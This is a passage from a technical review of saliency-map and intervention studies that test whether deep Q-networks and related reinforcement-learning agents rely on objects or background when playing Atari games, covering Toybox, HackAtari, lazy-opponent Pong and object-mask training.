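| SLIC | 200 segments, compactness 10, smoothing width 0.25 | 2,000 |
| Quickshift | kernel size 1, maximum distance 2, colour ratio 0 | 1,500 |

The scale corresponds to the k that Sundar set to 300. Huber and colleagues tried no value above 101. A frame divided into 200 segments has an average of 35 pixels per segment, roughly a 6 × 6 square, so many superpixels would be pieces of wall or floor, or parts of an object.

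Using regions gave no general advantage. A version of LIME had the best score in 4 of the 16 original comparisons (four games, two outputs and two covers), and three of those were in Breakout. In Ms. Pac-Man, the game in Sundar's test, occlusion with 2 × 2 black squares beat every version of LIME with the black cover, narrowly for the Q-value and more clearly for advantage. Occlusion also did better with smaller squares, with a combined score during tuning of 6.76 for single pixels, 2.33 for 2 × 2 squares and −0.06 for 4 × 4 squares. Huber and colleagues chose 2 × 2 squares over single pixels because they had set a limit of three seconds per map.

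This is evidence against the idea that whole regions are inherently better units for explaining a DQN, but it doesn't test objects directly, because LIME's regions are not objects. LIME's linear model also treats each region's effect as independent of the others. The tuning used only ten states, all from Ms. Pac-Man, so the settings may not have suited the other games. The cleanest comparison would apply the same formula and fill to small patches, superpixels and detected objects in the same frames.

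Huber and colleagues chose the games partly because DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. Samek and colleagues found that the AOPC of an image classifier's maps tended to rise as the classifier became more accurate. Sundar's ranking comes from a game that DQNs play badly, so it may not hold for a stronger agent.

### Later tests

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network, VisionMask, to produce a saliency map for each action. They compared it with blur perturbation, SARFA, LIME, RISE and another trained explainer in six environments, including Ms. Pac-Man, and report that it was the most faithful in deletion and insertion tests. The Atari agents were trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns action probabilities directly, but the VizDoom agent was a DQN. Zuo and colleagues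 describe Iyer and colleagues' object saliency but did not include it in the comparison.

VisionMask is trained to highlight pixels so that the agent still picks the same action when it is shown only those pixels, and has no clear preference when it is shown only the rest. Insertion and deletion tests measure nearly the same thing, so they favour VisionMask even more than Sundar's test favours object saliency.

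Saliency maps for a DQN are hard to check because nobody knows the right map. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console itself, whose workings are completely known. They built two versions of the console that reproduce the memory and screen exactly in 64 games and supply gradients from the pixels back to the program and memory. A researcher can therefore check whether a gradient map identifies the part of the machine that produced a pixel. Their only demonstration so far is a small one that traces the path from the joystick to the screen. A method that passed would be more credible, but the test wouldn't show which objects a particular DQN uses.

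Another approach is to measure how well the agent plays after features are removed. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes removing the features that an explanation marks as critical and recording the loss in performance, or removing the others and checking that performance barely changes. The second version would give direct evidence on whether objects drive the choice of action, because if a DQN plays just as well with the background masked, it doesn't need the background.

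*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies this idea to robot policies that act on images and language. It removes the top-ranked blocks of the input, reruns the whole task from the same starting point, and measures the loss of success. Its own ranking scored 0.81 on this deletion test, compared with 0.67 for a ranking by immediate effect on the robot's action and 0.28 for random order. LOO, which removes one block at a time, as object saliency does with objects, scored 0.78, not clearly worse than the best. But when the robot received only the top-ranked blocks, LOO scored 0.017 and the best method 0.104. Removing blocks one at a time found inputs that the robot needed, but was much worse at finding a set that was enough for the task. If this also holds for a DQN, an object map could correctly mark a ghost as important and still omit other things the agent needs to avoid it.

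## Evidence from changing objects inside the game

Object saliency paints over an object in the frame but leaves it in the game. A researcher who can edit the game's memory, or who has rewritten the game, can make a game-state intervention, which removes the object itself and lets the game draw the frame. This produces s_game, the frame that object masking lacks, so the researcher can measure the object's effect without the effect of painting over it.

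The game also continues from the edited state. The researcher can move an object instead of deleting it, let the agent play on, and compare the final scores. A change in the final score shows an effect on how the agent plays, whereas an object map describes one output for one frame.

However, the game can draw frames that the network may never have seen. For example, no training run would contain a Ms. Pac-Man maze with two ghosts missing for the whole game, though the game can draw one. If the agent then plays badly, it may have relied on the ghosts, or the frame may be too unfamiliar.

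### Three classes of intervention

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) classifies changes to the game by what they alter. A semantic concept is something a person would name in the scene, such as a tunnel through a wall of bricks.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adversarial noise |
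| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | teleporting the player |

The term "fat-hand" comes from work on causal models and describes a change that is meant to affect one thing but also disturbs another. How a change is classified depends on the claim being tested. For example, mirroring a Breakout screen keeps the tunnel intact, so it suits a test of whether the agent aims at tunnels, but it would be a fat-hand change in a test of whether the agent prefers the right-hand side.

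Painting over an object is normally a distortion, because the game state does not change. Atrey and colleagues say that object maps may sometimes produce the other two classes. For instance, blacking out a brick in Breakout gives the same picture as when the ball has destroyed it.

### What researchers had concluded from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed 90 papers to see how researchers use saliency maps. They found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in all. Every claim treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

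Of the claims, 21 were based on gradient maps, 11 on blur maps, 9 on attention maps, and the remaining 5 on object saliency. Attention maps show how a specially built network weights parts of its input. None of the 5 object saliency claims comes from the Carnegie Mellon papers or Sundar's thesis. Three are from a 2018 paper by Goel and colleagues and concern how a network divides the frame into objects, for example by splitting the Breakout paddle into a left and a right half.

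The other two are from a 2019 paper on deep Q-networks by Annasamy and Sycara, who supported each with an experiment. The maps suggested that the agent had memorised positions in Ms. Pac-Man, so Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and continued along its old route. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, which helped it clear a triangle of ships. When the researchers inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

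These experiments could have proved the claims wrong, but Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could refute another claim, that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They recommend a fixed form for such claims, stating what is salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results, so that a researcher can change the game and check whether the prediction holds.

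Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this form on agents trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which is closely related to the A3C method described earlier. The agents played Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state researchers can set directly. *Toybox* (2019) explains that such tests have to resume play from an arbitrary edited state, which the standard Atari software did not allow at the time. Atrey and colleagues made gradient, blur and object saliency maps, and defined an object's saliency as the average saliency within a box around it.

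### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often cut a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks from above. Saliency maps light up at the tunnel, and the hypothesis was:

- the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and it manoeuvres the paddle to hit the ball there.

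If so, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways by different amounts. In other frames, they mirrored the brick pattern, either alone or together with the ball and paddle. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well didn't restore the original saliency pattern, and neither did mirroring the whole scene.

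These results come from blur maps. The paper presents no gradient or object maps for Breakout and no correlations, so this case does not test object saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the saliency depends on where the tunnel is. As far as the maps can show, then, the agent has no general ability to recognise tunnels, but it may still aim at tunnels in the place where it usually makes them. The experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so it tests the interpretation of the maps more than the agent's behaviour.

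### The score in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player runs along the lines of a grid, earns points for each segment of line covered for the first time, and has to avoid five enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's own figure, which led to a second hypothesis:

- the score is salient, so the agent has learned to use it as a guide to the board, and it follows similar paths from game to game.

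This is plausible because Amidar is deterministic. An agent that always takes the same route could use the score to track its progress.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, fixed it at one number for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it fall at every step. Each condition had 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps.

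The agents earned less reward under all four changes, usually because they died early. The object saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. Atrey and colleagues then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency, relative to normal play. With the intermittent resets, the correlation was 0.27 for object maps and −0.10 for blur maps. The other changes gave these correlations:

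| Displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Falling from 3,000 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

All of these correlations are weak, and even the strongest, 0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. In the text, Atrey and colleagues describe the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one change, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four, with only the fixed score insignificant (p = 0.20). The method could also have created some of the correlation. They set saliency to zero once an agent had died, so more deaths would lower both saliency and reward.

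They conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, since similar maps went with very different results. This is a fair criticism of inferring a strategy from a map. However, changing the digits harmed the agents' play, so the agents did depend on them, as the maps suggested. An object map can correctly mark the score as important, but it can't show what the agent uses the score for.

### The distance to an enemy

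Enemies near the player seemed to be more salient than distant ones, so the third hypothesis was:

- an enemy is salient, so the agent has learned to identify enemies close to it, and it avoids collisions.

Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured saliency again. If the hypothesis were right, the correlations would be clearly negative.

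| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved | Gradient map, normal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.08 |

The correlation of −0.30 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03. Its p-value is 0.35, and a correlation of −0.30 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value far below 0.001. For gradient maps with moved enemies, the paper reports zero for every slope, correlation and p-value. A correlation of zero cannot have a p-value of zero, so those entries show at most that the gradient maps did not respond.

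Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for any kind of map, but in normal play the blur maps have a weak negative correlation for all five enemies. This correlation almost disappears when the enemies are moved, so distance itself probably wasn't the cause. For example, an enemy might tend to be near the player in the same part of the board each game, and the network might respond to that location rather than to the distance.

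The result doesn't show that the agents ignore enemies. A close enemy that is moving away, or is on a line the player won't use, is no threat, so a good agent's saliency map need not depend on how close enemies are either. Moving an enemy may also make it seem to jump if the earlier frames in the network's input still show its old position.

### What carries over to a DQN

Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary because their aim was to show a method. Their A2C agents used the convolutional network from the 2015 DQN paper. Like A3C agents, however, they had no Q-values, so their object maps can't contain the score Li and colleagues defined. Atrey and colleagues describe saliency in general as the change in the logits, the raw action scores before softmax.

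The correlations above are therefore not estimates for a DQN. The method applies directly to DQNs, because Toybox can edit a game for any agent. The criticism that a saliency map of one frame can't establish a strategy also applies, because it doesn't depend on how the agent was trained.

Whether DQNs use the score display remains open and needs a separate test. In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues claimed from gradient maps that a DQN playing Breakout based its estimates on the score digits, since only the score distinguishes the second wall of bricks from the first. They suggested training an agent without those pixels, but didn't do so.

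### A Q-network on an edited Amidar board

An earlier study by Witty, Lee and colleagues, including Atrey and Jensen, did use a Q-network. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they rewrote Amidar so that they could edit the board, and trained a double DQN with a duelling design, which estimates V and A separately, as Rainbow does.

They distinguished states that the agent meets in its own play, states that it could reach but doesn't, and states that no sequence of moves can reach. They created unreachable states by editing the board before play began. They removed one to four enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already covered, or started the player somewhere new.

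Marking segments as covered and moving the player's starting position hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before the agent had covered a single segment. In one example, marking one segment as covered cut the reward to about a tenth, even though the agent had less of the board left to cover.

Agents trained on boards with covered segments earned 77% of the normal agent's reward, and agents trained with varied starting positions earned 90%, so these changes did not make the game itself much harder. Agents trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, which is strange because the game seems easier without enemies, and this makes that condition difficult to interpret.

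Witty and colleagues also compared the network's estimate of each state's value with the reward it then collected. In ordinary play, the errors were small and split about equally between overestimates and underestimates. In the edited states, the network always overestimated, and it did so most when it played worst.

This is a problem for object saliency, which relies on the network's estimate for an altered frame. If a change cut the reward an agent collects from 20 to 2 but the estimate stayed at 20, the object score would be zero, and the map would show nothing even though the agent was playing much worse. Witty and colleagues didn't make saliency maps, so how often this happens is unknown.

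Their results also show how hard it is to tell whether the agent stood still because it had been relying on the segment that changed or because the whole board was unfamiliar. In the network's last layer, the states that caused the worst play were far from anything in the training data. Training with 50 random moves at the start of each game nearly doubled the reward in every edited condition, probably because the agent had seen a wider range of boards.

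### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a simpler case because it has only three moving objects: the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle and the ball. To return the ball, the agent needs information about where the ball is going.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can learn to rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Their evidence came from an agent that chose its moves with a human-readable decision tree. In one frame, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

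The shortcut works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary pixel-based agents used the same shortcut by hiding the opponent's paddle while leaving it in the game. The main agents, trained with PPO, averaged 16.4 in normal Pong, where a perfect win scores 21 and random play scores about −20.7. With the paddle hidden, their scores fell to the level of random play. The scores of DQNs dropped similarly.

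Pong remains playable with the opponent's paddle hidden. Delfosse and colleagues trained a decision-tree agent without any information about the opponent, and it averaged 17.5 in normal Pong and also played well with the paddle hidden.

The saliency maps did not reveal this. For both the PPO agents and the DQNs, they highlighted the ball and the two paddles, as a person would expect of an agent that understood the game. The network may well respond to all three objects, as the maps suggest. But the maps can't show what the agent uses each object for, and a viewer would assume that it used the ball to decide where to move and the opponent's paddle to decide where to aim. The maps also can't show how the agent acts when two objects that normally move together stop doing so.

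An object map might have done somewhat better, since a large score for the opponent's paddle and a small one for the ball would have looked suspicious. Hiding the paddle for a whole game is much like masking it in one frame, so the experiment is a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' terms. The agents may have failed partly because a Pong screen with one paddle is unusual.

A second version of the game avoids this objection by leaving both paddles visible. The opponent returns the ball, then stands still until the agent has hit it back. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) describe in *HackAtari* how they made this version, which they call Lazy Enemy. The source code of Atari games isn't public, so they edit the console's memory while the game runs. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in memory cells 21 and 50. Writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at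 the next step, so they write to cell 21.

PPO agents trained on normal Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so the modified game is easy to win. The agent can still use the ball to determine where to go, and only the opponent's movement is no longer informative. This is strong evidence that the original agents depended on the opponent's paddle.

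Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with agents trained for longer and with several algorithms:

| Algorithm | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The DQN variants M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 all failed. IMPALA, an actor-critic method with a larger network, lost only three points. An agent trained on normal Pong can therefore cope with a lazy opponent, so at least one network can handle the new frames.

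This result is consistent with Sundar's claim that objects drive a DQN's decisions, because the opponent's paddle is an object. But it shows that we can't infer that the agent follows the ball just because the map marks the ball. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the paddle as a known distraction. It describes an expert Pong agent that constantly checks the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, though it needs neither to win. The paper's method masks such areas from agents that learn from the expert.

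### Simplified games

By 2025, HackAtari offered more than 224 variations on 33 games. Blüml and colleagues used it to make games simpler, reasoning that added difficulty then couldn't explain a drop in score. About 130 people practised 15 of the games and then played one variation each. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

The agents mostly did much worse. The figures below are averages of the middle half of the scores, for agents that never trained on the variations.

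| Change to the game | DQN before | DQN after | PPO before | PPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 | −2 | 99 | −1 |
| Freeway: all cars are black | 27 | 10 | 31 | 25 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 7,225 | 357 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 | 1,314 | 1,406 | 1,533 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 1,406 | 1,158 |
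| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 | 198 | 301 | 9 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 13,525 | 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 | 268 | 1,836 | 0 |
| Bowling: player shifted | 34 | 36 | 67 | 63 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 | 235,031 | 29,288 | 4,244 |

Unfamiliar frames don't always harm a DQN's play. Its score hardly changed in Bowling and quadrupled in Star Gunner, and recolouring all the bricks in Breakout did no harm. Novelty alone is therefore a less convincing explanation when a particular change does cause a collapse, as in Pong.

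But a lower score doesn't always mean the agent used the changed object to choose its moves. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents earn more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys removes those points. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO agents scored zero on the safe version even after training on it, because they never found the way to the joey. The same problem affects Seaquest, which rewards agents for shooting enemies. Pong and Space Invaders are more informative because the ways of scoring stay the same.

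The Space Invaders result is hard to explain with a simple account of objects. The DQN lost about two-thirds of its score when the shields moved by one pixel, a change that Blüml and colleagues describe as often too small for people to notice. The shields kept their shape and purpose, so the network seems to depend on their exact position on the screen, much as the saliency in Breakout depended on where the tunnel was. An object map would give the shields a score but could not reveal this sensitivity, because it only compares a shield in its usual place with no shield.

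Ms. Pac-Man bears more directly on Sundar's claim because the modified game changes the maze. If walls count as background, as they do in OCAtari, then changing the background lowered the DQN's score by 86%. This doesn't prove that background pixels matter more than ghosts or pellets, because a new maze also moves the pellets and changes the routes, and people found it harder too. The HackAtari paper interprets a similar drop for PPO agents as a sign that they follow a remembered pattern instead of navigating. In Star Gunner, by contrast, removing the mountains lowered the DQN's score only from 59,269 to 50,838.

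### Checking an object map against the game

Final scores measure the effect of a change over a whole game, while an object saliency map describes a single frame. A direct comparison would require testing a DQN on single frames, which none of these studies did.

In Pong, a researcher could take a frame in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are both high and create three more versions: one with the ball low, one with the paddle low, and one with both low. For each version, the game would have to redraw all four frames of the network's input so that nothing appears to jump. If the DQN's highest-valued move changes with the paddle and not with the ball, its choice depends on the paddle. Recording the action margin in each version would also show how strong the dependence is.

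The same frames would also let researchers check object saliency by comparing each object's usual score with one computed from a frame rendered by the game without that object. Repeating this over many frames and several games would show how often the scores in object maps have the wrong size or sign.

Software is no longer much of an obstacle. *JAXtari* (2026) rewrites Atari-style games to run on the same processors as the neural networks, and lets researchers list and edit the objects directly. Because these games are imitations, a DQN would ideally train on them before the test. Otherwise, small differences in the drawing could affect its play, as moving the shields by one pixel did in Space Invaders.

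## Evidence from training agents on objects

Researchers can also change what a network receives during training. Some experiments mark the objects in the input and check whether the agent plays better. Others remove everything except the objects and check whether the agent plays as well as it does with the full input.

### Marking the objects in the input

Li and colleagues gave their object-sensitive networks extra input layers called object channels. Each channel is a binary image for one type of object, with 1 at every pixel that belongs to such an object and 0 elsewhere. Ms. Pac-Man has six types, so the network receives six extra images, one of which shows only the ghosts. The program finds the objects by template matching in the latest frame only, so the channels show where the ghosts are but not which way they are moving. The network can still get the movement from the ordinary frames,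 which stay in the input.

Li and colleagues trained four kinds of network on five games, with and without the channels. Each network trained for 10 million frames, and its score is the average of 50 plays. Each cell below gives the score without the channels, followed by the score with them.

| Network | Freeway | Riverraid | Space Invaders | Bank Heist | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 26.9 → 27.1 | 5,418 → 5,823 | 1,537 → 1,528 | 183 → 193 | 1,503 → 1,593 |
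| Double DQN | 29.3 → 29.6 | 10,324 → 10,613 | 2,567 → 2,585 | 987 → 978 | 2,029 → 2,453 |
| Duelling DQN | 21.5 → 21.8 | 16,983 → 18,752 | 5,893 → 5,923 | 1,056 → 1,098 | 1,614 → 1,827 |
| A3C | 30.3 → 30.7 | 12,312 → 13,215 | 23,242 → 24,027 | 956 → 1,023 | 617 → 829 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the channels raised the DQN's score by 6% and the double DQN's by 21%. In Freeway, they added only about 1%. Li and colleagues suggest that the channels help more in games with more types of object, and Freeway has only two. The object-sensitive network scored slightly lower in two cases, the DQN in Space Invaders and the double DQN in Bank Heist. Li and colleagues nevertheless claim at one point that every object-sensitive method did better, and Iyer and colleagues repeat this.

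Li and colleagues don't report the spread of these scores or how many times they trained each network. Averaging over 50 plays reduces the effect of luck within a game but not the differences between training runs, which can be large. Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network ten times on Frostbite, and their standard error implies a standard deviation between runs of about half the mean score. If scores on Ms. Pac-Man vary this much, a 6% gain could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, since 18 of the 20 comparisons favour the channels.

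The gains from marking objects seem to conflict with Sundar's claim that objects matter most to a network's decisions. If an ordinary DQN already found the objects in the frame and based its choices on them, marking them should add little. The higher scores suggest that the ordinary network was missing some of this information or needed longer to learn to extract it.

### Where the two networks disagree

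Li and colleagues also sampled 1,000 states from a person's game of Ms. Pac-Man and compared the moves of the double DQN and its object-sensitive version. The two networks chose the same action in 98% of the states.

This agreement is surprisingly high, because walls often make several of the nine actions equivalent, so two equally good networks could easily choose different ones. The networks disagree in only about 20 states, yet their scores differ by 21%. Those few decisions may be enough to explain the difference, because one wrong turn can lose a life, or the networks may differ more in the situations they reach in their own play. Li and colleagues don't report how often two ordinary double DQNs from separate training runs agree, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to the channels.

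Li and colleagues illustrate the remaining 2% with a state in which Pac-Man is just to the right of a ghost. The person went right to escape. The object-sensitive network also chose right, and its object map highlights the ghost. The double DQN chose left, and its map highlights a pellet on the left but not the ghost. They conclude that the double DQN went left without detecting the ghost.

The first map supports this, because a ghost directly to the left should greatly lower the Q-value of going left, and painting over it apparently made little difference. But the maps aren't a fair comparison of the two networks, because one is for the Q-value of going left and the other is for going right. The object-sensitive network also receives the ghost twice, once in the frame and once in a channel, and Li and colleagues don't say whether they clear the channel when they remove the ghost.

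Two more examples in the paper's appendix are less clear. In one, a ghost is below Pac-Man. The double DQN goes right and the object-sensitive network goes up, and Li and colleagues call both choices reasonable. In the other, Pac-Man is in the upper right corner. The double DQN heads down towards distant pellets, while the object-sensitive network goes right, through the exit that leads to the left side of the screen. Its map highlights pellets on that side, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it has learned how the exit works. It may have, but a map of value could also highlight those pellets if the network's value estimate included reward from reaching them by another route.

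### Training on object masks alone

Object channels can't show whether a network could do without the picture, because the picture is always there. Davidson and Lake tested this with Rainbow, the improved DQN that Sundar also used. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and has to avoid dangerous animals. Davidson and Lake used colour and position to make eight masks for each frame, covering such things as the player, the floes, the igloo, the land and the animals. They trained ten networks on each kind of input. These are the scores after the equivalent of seven days of continuous play, with standard errors:

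| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Frames | 9,748 ± 1,652 |
| Frames and eight masks | 14,277 ± 1,282 |
| Eight masks without frames | 14,698 ± 2,038 |
| Frames and one mask for all moving objects | 13,169 ± 1,209 |

The networks without frames did at least as well as the others, so there is no sign that leaving out the frames hurt performance. Their lead over the networks with only frames is a little less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The masks didn't speed up early learning, except perhaps the single combined mask. After one day, the networks with that mask scored 4,426, while all the others scored about 2,400.

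Davidson and Lake then blanked one mask at a time in the trained networks. Scores collapsed when they blanked the mask for the player, the land, the floes or the igloo. Blanking the masks for dangerous animals did much less harm. Blanking the mask for edible fish raised the median score of the networks trained only on masks. Davidson and Lake think the fish distracted these networks from finishing the level.

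Scores fell about as much in the networks that also received frames, although the missing object was still visible in the frames. In another test, Davidson and Lake surrounded the player with aliens from Space Invaders. The networks with frames and masks raised their value estimates when the masks marked the aliens as fish and lowered them when the masks marked them as dangerous. These networks evidently relied on the masks and made little use of the pixels. Li and colleagues' object-sensitive networks may have relied on their object channels in the same way, in which case we can infer little from their behaviour about how an ordinary DQN uses a frame.

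The land mask makes the result harder to use as evidence for objects, because many people would consider the land part of the background, and the networks couldn't play without it.

### Removing the background

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, removed the background in 12 Atari games before training. They call the method OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking). It takes each object's rectangle from OCAtari and makes one of four kinds of input:

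- Object masks keep the picture inside each rectangle and blank out the rest.
- Binary masks fill every rectangle with the same value, so all objects look alike apart from their size and position.
- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate binary image, like Li and colleagues' channels but without the frame.

All the agents in the comparison trained with PPO for 40 million frames, including the full-frame version, which the paper calls "DQN-like" only because of its input. Each score below averages the middle half of the results from 30 plays, ten from each of three training runs.

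| Game | Full frame | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 449 | 526 |
| Bank Heist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,330 | 1,300 | 1,274 |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 |
| Freeway | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| Frostbite | 47 | 47 | 47 | 52 | 49 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
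| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 906 | 912 | 802 | 988 |

Blüml and colleagues conclude that object-level information alone is "sufficient for effective policy learning". That seems right for most of these games. Frostbite neither supports nor contradicts it, because none of the PPO agents learned to play that game. The most striking result is in Ms. Pac-Man, where agents that never saw the maze walls beat the full-frame agent by a wide margin. These agents could still learn the layout, because the pellets line the corridors and an agent can learn a fixed maze by bumping into its walls.

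Blüml and colleagues then tested the same agents on altered versions of the games, without further training.

| Change to the game | Full frame | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: red player, blue opponent | −2 | 77 | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| Riverraid: second set of colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 8,164 | 7,995 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | −4 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 12 |
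| Ms. Pac-Man: second maze | 168 | 435 | 426 | 384 | 264 |

The masked agents handled new colours well, but for three of the masks this follows almost directly from their design. A binary mask contains no colour, so recolouring the boxers does not change the agent's input. Object masks keep the objects' appearance, and the agents that used them lost about a fifth of their score in Boxing.

The Pong result is more interesting because the masks still show both paddles, so the agents could have used the opponent's paddle as a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masking, together with the convolutional network's bias towards nearby pixels, leads the agent to use the ball. This explanation is weak, since the full-frame agent has the same kind of network and Pong has little background to remove. The results also vary a lot. The 95% interval for binary masks runs from −2 to 20. C51, a DQN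 variant trained on ordinary frames, scored 18 against the lazy opponent in this paper, but −13 in the HackAtari experiments described earlier.

Every agent failed in the second Ms. Pac-Man maze. The masked agents had learned to play one maze by training on objects, but they couldn't transfer that learning to another.

### Objects as a list of coordinates

Blüml and colleagues followed this work with *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which renames the planes object channels and studies them as a way to stop agents from learning shortcuts. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, trained PPO agents on 13 Atari games without images, using only a list of each object's type, position and velocity. They trained each agent five times and scaled the scores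 so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

| Input | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | convolutional | 0.69 |
| Positions on the screen | fully connected | 0.62 |
| Positions on the screen | transformer | 0.54 |
| Positions relative to the player | fully connected | 0.77 |
| Positions relative to the player | transformer | 1.10 |

A transformer is a network that can relate each object in the list to every other. When given the objects' positions on the screen, both networks scored below the agent that learned from frames. Giving the positions relative to the player (or, in games like Pong, to the player's paddle) doubled the transformer's score. Whether object information is enough for good play therefore depends on how it is represented.

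Derstroff and colleagues also shifted the whole scene by a few pixels without changing the objects' arrangement. The frame-based agent lost 88% of its score. The transformer lost 50% when given screen positions and almost nothing when given relative positions, because the shift didn't change that input. An agent trained on frames apparently ties its moves to screen positions, much as the DQN in Space Invaders depended on the exact position of the shields.

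### Enough to play well, but not necessarily used

An agent trained on masks has to use the objects, because it receives nothing else. Its success therefore doesn't show what an agent trained on full frames uses, since that agent can rely on anything that helps it earn reward. In Pong, for example, the ball and the agent's own paddle are enough to play well, yet networks trained with the opponent's paddle visible came to depend on it.

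Riverraid shows the same gap for the background. The player flies a jet along a river and crashes on touching the banks. OCCAM's masks remove the river, but the masked agents still scored about 8,000, slightly more than the full-frame agent. When Blüml and colleagues replaced the winding river with a straight one, the masked agents' scores fell by between 63% and 67%, while the full-frame agent's fell by only 15%, from 7,849 to 6,689. Presumably the masked agents had memorised the river's course, while the full-frame agent used the visible banks to steer. The masked agents' high scores on the original game therefore don't show that the full-frame agent ignored the river.

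Blüml and colleagues also tested a DQN trained on ordinary frames, and its score rose from 8,987 to 13,066 on the straight river. They didn't train a DQN on masks, so the comparison is less direct than for PPO. But it is hard to see how the DQN could have followed an unfamiliar river so well without using the banks. If the banks count as background, this is evidence against the claim that objects matter most.

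The background was less helpful to Davidson and Lake's Rainbow networks. Those trained only on frames often failed to predict the large reward a finished igloo was about to earn when the level had a dark background, although the igloo looked the same as before. The networks with masks did predict it. The frame-trained networks' estimates therefore depended on the colour behind the object as well as on the object.

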